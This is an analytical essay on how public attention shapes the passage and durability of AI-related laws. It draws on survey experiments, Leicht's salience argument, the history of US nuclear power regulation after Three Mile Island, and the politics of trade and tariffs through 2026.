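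Asking for the most important *issue* instead of the most important problem doesn't help much, because the answers are strikingly similar. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues*, concluded that an effective measure of importance "remains elusive". Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, used data from the 2005 election to show that people who were not particularly knowledgeable often named whatever was prominent in the campaign.

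So while prices worry people more, low numbers for AI are weak evidence that they don't care about it. A rise in AI's share of the answers during an economic slump will be much better evidence of growing salience than the same rise in good times.

### An experiment in politicizing AI

Politicians can try to raise an issue's salience by talking about it. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when politicians do this with AI. They surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results later.

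The researchers randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or no statement. The optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could go on. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they would sign one of three matching petitions on Change.org.

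Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition, with 17% choosing the pessimistic petition, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one. The table gives each statement's effect relative to this group, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition, all countries | Willing to sign a petition, United States |
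|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 | −5.1 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 | −5.1 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (not significant) | +2.4 (not significant) |

Battiston and colleagues' conclusion that politicizing AI reduces engagement is broader than their results. People became less willing to sign after reading that AI would be good for the economy or that its effects were uncertain. The pessimistic statement, which is closest to what a campaigner against AI would say, raised demand for intervention the most and didn't reliably change willingness to sign. When the countries were analyzed separately, the falls in willingness were statistically significant only in the United States. Among people over 65, the pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign by 6.7 points, though the researchers tested many subgroups and some would show an effect by chance.

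The gap between what people said and what they did matters more for a forecast. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3%, roughly 340 people, did. Slightly more than half of the signers chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers couldn't trace signatures back to the statements, so the experiment can't show whether the statements changed what people did. But signing an online petition takes less effort than almost any other political act, and only about one in fourteen of those who said they would sign did so.

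The experiment may also explain why parties had left AI alone. The statements mostly weakened people's existing beliefs. Optimists became more worried about jobs, and pessimists became less keen on intervention. Parties look for issues that divide voters, so an issue on which voters drift toward the middle is less useful to them. Battiston and colleagues add that nobody yet knows who will gain and lose from AI in the long run, so a party can't tell which voters to court.

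Two months later they questioned 2,991 of the same people again and found no lasting effect of the statements on policy preferences. That is a reason not to expect much from a single speech, but it is weak evidence about a campaign that repeats its message for a year.

The survey is also old for this subject. In late 2024, data centers weren't yet a major issue on local ballots, and party leaders hardly mentioned AI in their posts. The survey's statements covered jobs but not electricity bills, children's safety or catastrophic risk. A repeat in 2027 could get different answers, especially in the United States, where people have since heard many more real politicians talk about AI.

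### Does attention improve the law?

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, thinks advocates of regulation should be careful about wanting more public attention to the issue. In *Seductive Salience*, he argues that once part of AI policy becomes salient, politicians attach it to whatever they were already fighting about. Bernie Sanders, whose main cause is corporate power, calls for a pause in AI development, and Josh Hawley, who campaigns against big technology companies, becomes a critic of AI labs. Whether an AI bill passes then depends on how strongly people connect AI with the older grievance and how angry they are about that grievance. A jump in unemployment could get an AI bill passed even if AI had nothing to do with the jump.

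Leicht thinks such volatility is tolerable when the goal is to stop something. The proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed because a coalition ranging from Nashville artists to people who fear human extinction opposed it, though its members don't agree on what to do instead. Leicht counts frontier safety rules and international treaties among the policies where a clumsy version can do more harm than none, and would like experts and companies to settle them before the public gets involved. But Leicht thinks policies that redistribute income after large job losses could never pass without public pressure, and that their advocates should prepare good versions now for politicians to pick up when the demand arrives.

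Other people worried about AI draw the opposite conclusion, describing three ways public hostility could restrain companies. First, it makes speaking out easier for insiders, since whistleblowers and journalists can expect a sympathetic audience. Second, it pushes companies into public promises that investors and regulators can later use against them. ExxonMobil, for example, published climate risk reports in 2018 after pressure from shareholders. Third, it creates friction through local bans, investigations by state attorneys general, and the constant risk that a candidate for office will target a company. Friction can work even if each measure fails, because companies spend money to avoid the next one.

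Supporters of this view also think public opinion is better at stopping things than at starting them, so they agree with Leicht more than it seems. They disagree mainly about what happens when the public isn't paying attention. Culpepper's evidence suggests that companies usually get their way then. Leicht answers that AI differs from tobacco, where small charities faced a rich industry, because the people who want AI regulation have money, good ideas and access to policymakers. Leicht also argues that companies should prefer a careful compromise now to a much harsher law later.

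The second half of this answer depends on the threat of future salience, so quiet bargaining works best when companies believe that voters are about to get angry. If they expect the anger to pass, as Downs would, they have little reason to bargain. Leicht is more convincing about the quality of laws than about whether quiet bargaining would produce any. If Leicht is right about quality, though, high salience makes a law more likely to pass but probably less likely to last, because the law is less precise and its supporters agree on less.

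### Why some laws last

Downs wrote that the institutions created at the height of attention "almost always persist", but his example, the Office of Economic Opportunity, did not. The agency was set up in 1964 to run the War on Poverty. In 1973 an official appointed by Richard Nixon began to close it, until a federal court ruled that this was unlawful. Congress replaced it with another agency in 1975 and abolished that one through a budget bill in 1981. Some of its programs lasted much longer. Head Start, which provides preschool for poor children, moved to another department in 1969 and was still running half a century later, with teachers and parents all over the country who would have noticed if it closed.

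Federal programs end more often than their reputation suggests. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied domestic programs created since 1971 and found that a program's chances of survival depend heavily on how much the party makeup of Congress has changed since the program began. Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan found that how soon Congress amends a major law depends both on political conditions when the law passed and on what happens later. Amendments can also strengthen a law, as in 1990, when Congress made the Clean Air Act stricter.

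In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik asked why some reforms last and others unravel. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and later abolished the agency that had set their fares and routes. Airlines rebuilt their networks around hub airports, and soon the old system no longer existed. The tax reform of 1986 lowered rates and closed many loopholes, but lobbyists could still ask the same committees for new tax breaks, and over the years they got many of them. Patashnik argues that winning the original vote isn't enough, and that a reform lasts if it changes who has a stake in the policy and what they have invested in it.

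A law can also provoke opposition to itself, which political scientists call counter-mobilization. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans, to protect them from very high medical bills, and paid for it partly with a surtax on better-off retirees. Many of those retirees already had private coverage for the same costs, and they protested so fiercely that Congress repealed the law within a year and a half. AI companies are far better organized than the retirees were, and they would bear the costs of a strict law long before the public saw any benefit.

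*Veto points*, the places where someone can block a change, protect a law once it exists. In 2017 Republicans tried to repeal much of the Affordable Care Act through a budget bill, but failed in the Senate by one vote. Five months later they used another budget bill to cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero, which gutted one central part of the law in the sense used here. The rules on budget bills can also protect a law. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have closed the audit regulator set up by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and given its work to another agency, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that a budget bill could not do this.

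*Private enforcement*, which lets people who have been harmed sue, keeps a law working even if the responsible agency stops bringing cases. Since 2008 Illinois has allowed residents to sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent, and Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle one such case. Texas has a similar law that only the attorney general can enforce, and the first lawsuit under it came in 2022. Private suits also create opposition to the law, and in 2024 the Illinois legislature reduced the damages that companies could face, though residents kept the right to sue.

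A *sunset clause* ends a law on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it, so opponents can end the law without winning a vote to repeal it. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. It let the ban expire in 2004, although polls showed that most Americans wanted to keep it. Supporters of a strict AI law may have to accept a sunset clause to get the law through Congress, and would then have to win a renewal vote after public attention had faded.

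Companies that have already spent money to comply with a rule can become its defenders. In 2018 the main associations of American electric utilities asked the Environmental Protection Agency to leave its limits on mercury pollution in place, because their members had already spent more than $18 billion to comply. In 2020 the agency withdrew its legal justification for the limits but kept the limits themselves. An AI law is therefore most vulnerable between its passage and its start date, because companies that have not yet hired auditors and built reporting systems save the whole cost of compliance if the law goes away.

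Nobody has tested all these features together, and some matter far more than others, so the number of "yes" answers to the questions below is not the probability that a law will last. But a law that gets mostly "no" answers will need continued public attention to survive.

1. Did both parties supply votes for it?
2. Would opponents need a new law to get rid of it, and would that law be hard to pass?
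3. Does it stay in force until someone repeals it, with no expiry date?
4. Has it already taken effect?
5. Can people outside the responsible agency, such as private citizens or state attorneys general, enforce it?
6. Have companies spent money on compliance that they would lose if the rule disappeared?
7. Does an organized group benefit from it, and would that group notice if enforcement stopped?
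8. Are the people who bear its costs poorly organized, or few of them angry?
9. Is it safe from being overridden by a higher level of government?

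## Nuclear power in the United States

Nuclear power is the precedent people most often cite when they argue that a frightened public can stop a technology. According to Reason's *Nuclear Power* (2024), a "fearmongering campaign" after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island "effectively killed" the American industry. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, applies the lesson to AI, arguing that one large disaster could derail it.

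The history supports only part of this. Tight rules on new reactors lasted for decades, but utilities had stopped ordering reactors before the accident, and the industry had already lost its political protection.

### How the industry lost its protection

In 1954 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, a federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Utilities began ordering reactors in large numbers in the mid-1960s, and more than half of the public supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, according to CNAS.

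*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, uses nuclear power as a central case. It describes a *policy monopoly*, in which a few institutions control a subject and a favorable idea of that subject gives outsiders no reason to interfere. For nuclear power, the institutions were the Atomic Energy Commission, the nuclear companies, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which handled nearly all nuclear business in Congress. The favorable idea was that nuclear power would bring cheap electricity and technical progress.

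The monopoly broke up over about a decade. Disputes among scientists about reactor safety reached the press, and by about 1970 magazine coverage had turned from mostly favorable to mostly critical. Opponents took their case to places the Joint Committee didn't control, such as licensing hearings, courts, state governments and other congressional committees. Each of these produced more critical news, which drew in more opponents. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, giving its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and abolished the Joint Committee in 1977. The takeover rules Culpepper studied also favored business while few people were watching, but the nuclear case shows how quickly such an arrangement can end.

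Local opponents supplied much of the pressure. In the early 1960s, protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). A utility needed one federal license to build a reactor and another to run it, and residents could challenge the design in hearings on each. To make these challenges, opponents of the Diablo Canyon and Seabrook plants taught themselves reactor engineering and regulatory law, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*. In 1971 a federal court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that the Commission had to weigh the environmental effects of each plant, and licensing nearly stopped for more than a year while the Commission rewrote its procedures. Delays were expensive because utilities paid interest on unfinished reactors that earned nothing.

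In 1976, opponents of nuclear power in California put Proposition 15 on the June ballot, which would have restricted both existing and new plants. Shortly before the vote, the legislature passed a milder law that bars the state from approving a new plant until the federal government has approved a proven way to permanently dispose of the plant's most radioactive waste. Voters then rejected Proposition 15 by about two to one. The milder law, passed three years before the Three Mile Island accident, was still in force in 2025 because the country had no permanent site for the waste.

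### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the polls

On March 28, 1979, equipment failures and operator errors caused a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to lose cooling water, and part of its core melted. On average, people nearby received less radiation than they get from natural sources in two days, according to Poberejsky and Gex's *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (2024). But *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a cover-up, had opened less than two weeks earlier, and the plant's operator made reassuring statements it later had to retract. The accident took up 40% of evening television news in the first week, according to *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*.

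That essay, which draws on a 1994 review of polls by Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap, reports that about 60% of Americans supported building more plants before the accident and 30% opposed it. Immediately afterwards, about 45% were on each side. By 1984 nearly two-thirds opposed expansion, according to CNAS. The thermostatic model does not easily explain this, because nobody was ordering reactors by then and the rules had become stricter, so demand for restraint should have eased. Either the accident or high construction costs, which were reaching electricity bills, had changed how much nuclear power people wanted.

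In 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union exploded, killing about 30 people at the time and more later from cancer. American utilities had not ordered a new reactor for eight years, so few new projects remained for the disaster to stop.

Connecticut, Wisconsin, Kentucky, Illinois and West Virginia followed California between 1979 and 1996 with similar conditions on waste. Voters in Montana, Oregon and Massachusetts passed laws requiring a public vote on any new plant, and Minnesota banned new plants in 1994. The last order for a plant came in 1978, so most of these laws restricted plants that nobody was trying to build.

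Gallup has since asked three questions about nuclear power that are easy to confuse. *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports the series on using nuclear energy to provide electricity, and Gallup (2026) reports the other two.

| What Gallup asked about | First result | Least favorable result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using nuclear energy for electricity | 57% favor, 37% oppose (1994) | Majority opposed (2016) | 61% favor, 35% oppose (2025) |
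| Building a nuclear plant in your area | 34% favor, 63% oppose (2001) | Same as first | 45% favor, 53% oppose (2026) |
| More or less emphasis on nuclear power | 37% more, 32% less (2013) | 32% more, 35% less (2019) | 46% more, 25% less (2026) |

The question about the use of nuclear power covers existing plants. Someone could want to keep those and oppose new ones, so the 57% support in 1994 doesn't show that opinion had recovered from the opposition of 1984. The return to majority support is clearer after 2016. Gallup suggests that cheap gas may explain that year's low point and that inflation since 2021 may have helped the recovery. Bisconti Research (2026) finds that people who consider energy a more serious problem are more favorable to nuclear power. Opinion seems to depend on energy prices at least as much as on memories of accidents.

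Nuclear power now also divides Republicans and Democrats less than the five other energy sources in Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026). Counting independents who lean toward each party, 52% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats want more emphasis on nuclear power.

In a March 2026 Gallup poll, 71% of respondents opposed an AI data center in their area and 53% opposed a nuclear plant. Opposition to a nearby nuclear plant has never exceeded 63% in Gallup's polling, according to *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, but Gallup began asking only in 2001, long after the two accidents. Familiarity may reduce hostility to data centers, as it seems to have done for reactors. Surveys from 2005 to 2015 found that 86 to 90% of people within 16 km of a nuclear plant viewed nuclear power favorably, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's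 *Why Some Nations Choose Nuclear Power*. Familiarity may not be the only reason, since plants also bring jobs and tax revenue, and people who dislike reactors may avoid living near one.

### Did the backlash kill the industry?

In the essay *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, Koomey and Nate Hultman compare the history of reactor orders with the date of the accident. The table combines their figures with Poberejsky and Gex's figure for 1980 to 1984.

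| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1973 | Utilities place their last orders for reactors that they will finish |
| 1974 to 1975 | Spare generating capacity jumps to 27% and then 35% of peak demand, when utilities aim for 15 to 20% |
| Late 1970s | Growth in electricity use falls to about 3% a year, from about 7% before 1973 |
| 1978 | Utilities place their last order of the century |
| March 1979 | Three Mile Island |
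| 1979 to 1981 | Interest rates peak at around 20% |
| 1980 to 1984 | Utilities cancel 32 reactors already under construction, compared with 3 before the accident |

Hultman and Koomey's *Three Mile Island* (2013) points out that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Utilities had expected electricity demand to keep growing at 7% a year, which doubles it in about ten years. At the slower rate of 3%, doubling takes about 23 years, so many of the plants on order had no customers. Reactors suffered most because they take longest to build and nearly all their cost comes before they sell any power. A 1978 law also let independent companies compete to supply electricity, which made it harder for utilities to pass the cost of a failed project on to customers.

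The last row of the table is the best evidence on the other side. After the accident, utilities abandoned projects they had already spent heavily on, and new safety rules forced expensive changes to half-built plants. Poberejsky and Gex therefore estimate the accident's effect with a *synthetic control*. They combine data from other countries to match US reactor construction before 1979, and treat the difference after 1979 as the effect of the accident. They conclude that without the accident, the United States could have had 200 more reactors today.

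The method works only if nothing other than the accident set the United States apart after 1979. But American utilities had large overcapacity and faced new competition, while France's state-owned utility went on building under a government plan. The model also implies an American grid nearly five times larger than the real one and reactors about three times as powerful, which is hard to believe at a time when utilities couldn't sell the power they had. The 200 reactors are therefore better evidence that the United States diverged from other countries than that the accident caused the divergence.

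Koomey's explanation has weaknesses too. Csereklyei's *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2013) studied 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and found that energy consumption affected reactor construction but interest rates and inflation had no significant effect. Slower growth in demand is therefore a better-supported explanation than expensive credit, though an average across countries could hide an effect of credit costs in the United States.

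A more serious objection is that the 40% figure rules out the accident as the cause but not the wider backlash. The anti-nuclear movement was already intervening in hearings and lawsuits before 1979, and safety rules were already getting stricter. According to AI Impacts, reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, and rule changes during construction were especially damaging. Political pressure probably caused some of that increase. But costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident, and American companies often started building with as little as 10% of the design complete. Nobody has convincingly separated these causes.

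Utilities had already stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident was probably not the main reason. It did help cause the cancellation of some projects under construction, and opposition in general made plants slower and more expensive to build. Even so, the number of operating reactors rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990, as utilities completed the plants they didn't cancel.

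### What the 72 percent figure measures

CNAS cites statistical analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide, and says that countries were over 90 percent less likely to build plants after Chernobyl. The estimates probably come from the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, whose *Nuclear Inertia* (2011) describes a database of nearly 75 accidents and every nuclear power plant built between 1965 and 2000.

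Fuhrmann's academic version of the study, which Csereklyei reviews, used a logit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether a country starts building a plant in a given year. If that probability was 20% before the accident, a 72% fall would cut it to 5.6%. The number of reactors built could fall by a different percentage, because a country that starts six in a year counts the same as a country that starts one.

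The figure also describes many countries, not the United States. A model like this represents an accident with a variable that switches from 0 to 1 when the accident happens. Unless the other variables account for the slump in electricity demand, the estimated effect of the accident will include the effect of the slump.

Csereklyei measured the capacity under construction instead and found no worldwide effect of Three Mile Island. Chernobyl did have an effect, which wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years. The two studies' results for Three Mile Island differ partly because they measure different things. An estimate that depends so much on the method is not a reliable basis for predicting the effects of an AI accident.

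### Why the rules outlasted the fear

After 1979 the NRC required every plant to have a workable plan for evacuating nearby residents, which gave local governments a new way to obstruct a reactor. In 1983 Suffolk County, on Long Island, concluded that people near the Shoreham plant could not evacuate safely. The county and the state then refused to take part in planning. The utility finished the reactor at a cost of about $6 billion but agreed in 1989 to close it, before it had operated commercially.

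Courts also protected the state laws. Utilities argued that federal law preempted California's condition on waste because Congress had reserved nuclear safety for the federal government. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the condition because its purpose was economic. California said it was protecting customers from paying for plants that might have to close when their waste storage filled up. If Congress preempts only state rules on AI safety, state laws about electricity prices or fraud may survive in the same way.

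The condition on waste was also hard to satisfy. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study for permanent storage, but opposition in the state led to the project's cancellation, as the Kleinman Center explains. As a result, moratoriums in several other states stayed in force.

Meanwhile, the industry lost much of its ability to build reactors as engineers retired and suppliers left for other work. In 1992 Congress let utilities apply for a single license to build and operate a reactor, which removed one of the two stages at which opponents could intervene but did not bring back the lost workers and suppliers. Twenty years later, the NRC licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the first such approvals since Three Mile Island, according to *In the Shadow of Tomioka*. They opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than double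 the original cost estimate. In South Carolina, utilities abandoned two reactors of the same design in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

Divided government probably slowed construction too, but the evidence is weak. *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022) compares reactors around the world and finds that construction takes about 9.5% longer, or eight months for a typical large reactor, when a country's political decentralization is one standard deviation higher. The relationship disappears among reactors of the same model, perhaps because few countries build the same model.

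France and Germany show how much institutions matter. Both had similar public support for nuclear power, and both had protest movements. The French government adopted its plan for a mostly nuclear grid after the 1973 oil crisis without a parliamentary debate, and one state-owned utility bought all its reactors from one supplier. Opponents had no party in power and few opportunities to intervene, and nuclear power still supplies about 70% of French electricity. In Germany, opponents founded a party, the Greens, which entered the national government in 1998 and agreed to a slow phase-out. Angela Merkel's government postponed the phase-out in 2010, then restored it within months, after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. The last German reactors closed in April 2023. The first phase-out, without an accident behind it, had not survived a change of government. When the Fukushima accident happened,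 Germany already had a party with a permanent interest in the issue.

### How the rules loosened

Wisconsin repealed its moratorium in 2016, followed by Kentucky in 2017, Montana in 2021 and West Virginia in 2022. These laws had lasted between 26 and 43 years. Illinois allowed small reactors in 2023 and large ones in 2026. Public opinion doesn't explain the timing well. Gallup found 62% support for nuclear energy in 2010, but no such wave of repeals followed, and Wisconsin acted in the one year when Gallup found a majority opposed. As is usual in quiet politics, its legislators could repeal the law because few voters were thinking about it.

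Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 with large majorities from both parties, including an 88 to 2 vote in the Senate. The act lowered the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay the NRC and made efficiency part of the agency's mission. In May 2025 President Trump went further, ordering the NRC to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months and to finish rewriting its rules in the same time. Just Security points out that Trump's orders also shift much of the licensing authority to the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power. Congress had broken up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 to end the conflict of interest between promoting nuclear power and regulating it. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) adds that the NRC faces cuts to its budget and staff. A future president could reverse the orders more easily than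 Congress could repeal the act, but rebuilding the agency would take years.

AI companies helped create the demand for nuclear power. Carnegie expects data centers to use 12% of American electricity by 2028, up from 4.4%. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy more than 800 megawatts from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had reopened in 1985 and closed in 2019. Its owner plans to restart it with a federal loan as the Crane Clean Energy Center. Technology companies wanted power that runs day and night, so a rich and organized industry suddenly saw what it would lose if the old restrictions stayed.

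### How the case scores

Of the four links between public mood and lasting law, persistence was strong in the case of nuclear power, since majorities opposed new plants for years after the 1979 accident. Salience rose sharply after accidents but otherwise stayed mostly local. The popular account is wrong about enactment, because Congress never banned reactors, and both the reorganization of federal regulation and California's law came before the 1979 accident. The state laws survived several governors of both parties, so they easily count as durable.

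The survival checklist helps explain why, though the answers differ between the federal rules and the state moratoriums.

| Question | Federal licensing rules | State moratoriums |
|---|---|---|
| Votes from both parties? | Yes: a Democratic Congress created the NRC and a Republican president signed the law | Varied; voters passed some directly |
| New law needed to remove it, and hard to pass? | Partly: the NRC can rewrite its own rules | Partly: a state needs only ordinary majorities |
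| No expiry date? | Yes | Yes |
| Already in effect? | Yes | Yes |
| Can outsiders enforce it? | Yes, in hearings and courts | Yes, in state courts |
| Would companies lose money spent on compliance? | Partly: existing plants had paid for upgrades | No |
| Organized group that benefits? | Yes | Yes |
| Are those who pay poorly organized, or few of them angry? | Yes, until about 2020 | Yes, until about 2020 |
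| Safe from a higher level of government? | Yes | Mostly, after the 1983 ruling |

For AI, the most important question is who bears the cost of restrictions. For forty years, utilities had little reason to fight the restrictions on nuclear power because they had too much capacity and did not want to order reactors. Once companies badly wanted new plants, Congress and several states loosened the rules within a few years. AI developers already want to build, so a strict AI law would face that kind of opposition from its first day.

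## Opposition to free trade

Broad trade restrictions came almost two decades after the protests against trade, whereas most of the nuclear rules came while that protest movement was still active. In 1999 tens of thousands of people protested in Seattle against the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets the rules of trade between countries. The United States did not raise tariffs (taxes on imports) on a wide range of goods until 2018, and by then most Americans had a favorable view of trade.

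### Protest in the 1990s

In 1992 the United States, Canada and Mexico signed the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which removed most tariffs among them. Ross Perot, a businessman running for president as an independent, warned of a "giant sucking sound" of jobs leaving for Mexico and won 19% of the vote. Labor unions and many environmental groups also opposed NAFTA. That September, 48% of Americans told Gallup that foreign trade was a threat to the economy, and 44% called it an opportunity. But Bill Clinton supported the agreement, and in November 1993 the House passed it 234 to 200, with more Republicans than Democrats in favor.

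Opponents then had several successes in about two years. Clinton wanted Congress to renew *fast-track authority*, under which it votes on a finished trade agreement without amending or filibustering it. He withdrew the bill in November 1997 because too few Democrats supported it, and in September 1998 the House rejected another version by 243 to 180. Rich countries were also negotiating the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, which would have let foreign investors take governments to arbitration. Those talks collapsed in 1998, after campaigners put a leaked draft on the internet and France pulled out. In Seattle, the WTO failed to launch a new round of trade talks. Protesters delayed the opening by blocking the streets, but disagreements over farm subsidies and labor standards probably contributed more to the failure.

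None of this restricted existing trade, and most of it was soon undone. Six weeks after Seattle, 54% of Americans called trade an opportunity, about as many as in 1994. In May 2000 the House voted 237 to 197 to make normal trade terms with China permanent, and China joined the WTO in December 2001. Congress renewed fast track in 2002 and by 2011 had approved agreements with 16 more countries. Some votes were close, such as the House's 217 to 215 vote in 2005 for the agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic.

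### The China shock

Many economists expected workers who lost their jobs to imports to find others fairly soon. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson tested this in *The China Syndrome* (2013). They divided the mainland United States into 722 areas within which people commute to work, and compared those whose factories made the same goods as China with the rest. Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more, so the study used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase that came from changes in China.

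For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker in an area over a decade, the share of its working-age people with a manufacturing job fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Competition from China explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment from 1990 to 2007. In a later study with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, the three economists estimated that this competition eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs from 1999 to 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses. This was less than 2% of American jobs, but the losses were concentrated in places that depended on a few industries. Many of these places had still not recovered in 2019, although import growth had leveled off around 2010.

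With Kaveh Majlesi, they also found that areas more exposed to Chinese imports moved toward Republican presidential candidates. In congressional elections, exposed areas with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those where minorities were the majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and North Carolina in 2016, and therefore the presidency, if Chinese imports had grown half as fast.

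The effect is smaller than the calculation makes it seem. Trump won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania by less than one point each, so any factor worth a point in those states could have changed the result. The calculation also assumes that Trump would have run the same campaign if fewer factories had closed.

### Tariffs and the courts

By the 2016 election both main candidates opposed the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a 12-country trade agreement that Barack Obama's government had negotiated and Clinton had earlier praised. Trump announced the American withdrawal in his first week as president, as Gallup notes. From 2018 he raised tariffs on steel, aluminum and most Chinese goods without a vote in Congress, using powers that earlier Congresses had given presidents.

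Joe Biden eased the steel tariffs for several allies but kept the tariffs on China. In 2024 he raised some of them, including the tariff on Chinese electric cars, to 100%. Trump returned to office in 2025 and announced tariffs on most trading partners that April. By September the average tariff rate had reached 17.9%, the highest since 1934, according to a Yale estimate reported in PYMNTS's *American Consumers Facing Highest Tariff Rate in 90 Years* (2025).

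| Tariffs | Law the president used | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Steel and aluminum, 2018 | National security law of 1962 | Biden eased them for some allies; Trump raised them in 2025 |
| Chinese goods, 2018 | 1974 law on unfair trade practices | Biden kept them and raised some |
| Most countries, 2025 | Emergency powers law of 1977 | The Supreme Court struck them down in February 2026 |
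| 10% worldwide, February 2026 | Another part of the 1974 law, on payments deficits | The trade court ruled against them; they expired in July |
| Goods from 60 trading partners, July 2026 | The 1974 provisions on unfair trade practices | Under challenge in the trade court |

The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3, in a vote that cut across ideological lines (Popli, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Most of Trump's Tariffs Are Illegal*). It held that the 1977 law gives the president no power to impose tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*). Trump immediately replaced the tariffs, and an appeals court let the government keep collecting the new ones during the legal fight (ABC News, 2026, *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now*).

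The newest tariffs run from 10% to 12.5% and cover more than 99% of imported goods (Knauth, 2026, *US trade court to weigh challenge to Trump's forced labor tariffs*). The government says they penalize countries that fail to block goods made with forced labor, which four small businesses and 25 states call a pretext. The trade court scheduled a hearing for September 30, with a written ruling to follow. The government is also fighting an order to refund everyone who paid the illegal tariffs (Law360, *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ*). Courts have ended particular tariffs but have had much less success lowering the overall level.

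### Opinion turned while the tariffs stayed

Two polling series cover most of these years. Gallup asks whether foreign trade is more "an opportunity for economic growth through increased U.S. exports" or a threat from imports. The Pew Research Center asks whether free trade agreements have been good or bad for the country. Gallup nearly always conducts its poll in February, so an event listed for the same year may have happened after that year's poll.

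| Year | Gallup: opportunity | Pew: agreements good | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 44% | – | Perot campaigns against NAFTA |
| 2000 | 54% | – | Six weeks after Seattle |
| 2008 | 41% | – | Recession |
| 2009 | 44% | 52% | Recession |
| 2015 | 58% | 58% | TPP talks conclude |
| 2016 | 58% | 45% (October) | Trump campaigns against trade agreements |
| 2017 | 72% | 52% | Trump takes office and leaves the TPP |
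| 2018 | 70% | 56% | First broad tariffs |
| 2020 | 79% | – | Tariffs cover most Chinese goods |
| 2021 | 63% | – | Biden takes office |
| 2024 | 61% | 65% | Biden raises some tariffs |
| 2025 | 81% | – | Trump returns and raises tariffs |
| 2026 | 82% | – | The Supreme Court rules on the tariffs |

In the early years, Gallup found Americans warier of trade when the economy was weak, and 2008 was the only year in which a majority saw it as a threat. The economy can't explain why support for trade jumped 14 points between February 2016 and February 2017, or 20 points between 2024 and 2025. Both jumps came when a president who had campaigned for tariffs took office, and the thermostatic model predicts that opinion would then move toward trade.

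The timing of changes in opinion matches changes in the president's party better than changes in trade policy. Swift's *In US, Record-High 72% See Foreign Trade as Opportunity* reports a poll from February 1–5, 2017, when Trump had left the TPP, which had never taken effect, but had not raised any tariffs. Favorable views fell by 16 points between February 2020 and February 2021, although the tariffs were still in place. Opinion barely moved between February 2025 and February 2026, when tariffs rose most, but this comparison is weaker than the others because favorable views had little room left to rise. The increase from 70% to 79% between 2018 and 2020 is the best evidence in the series that people also reacted to the tariffs.

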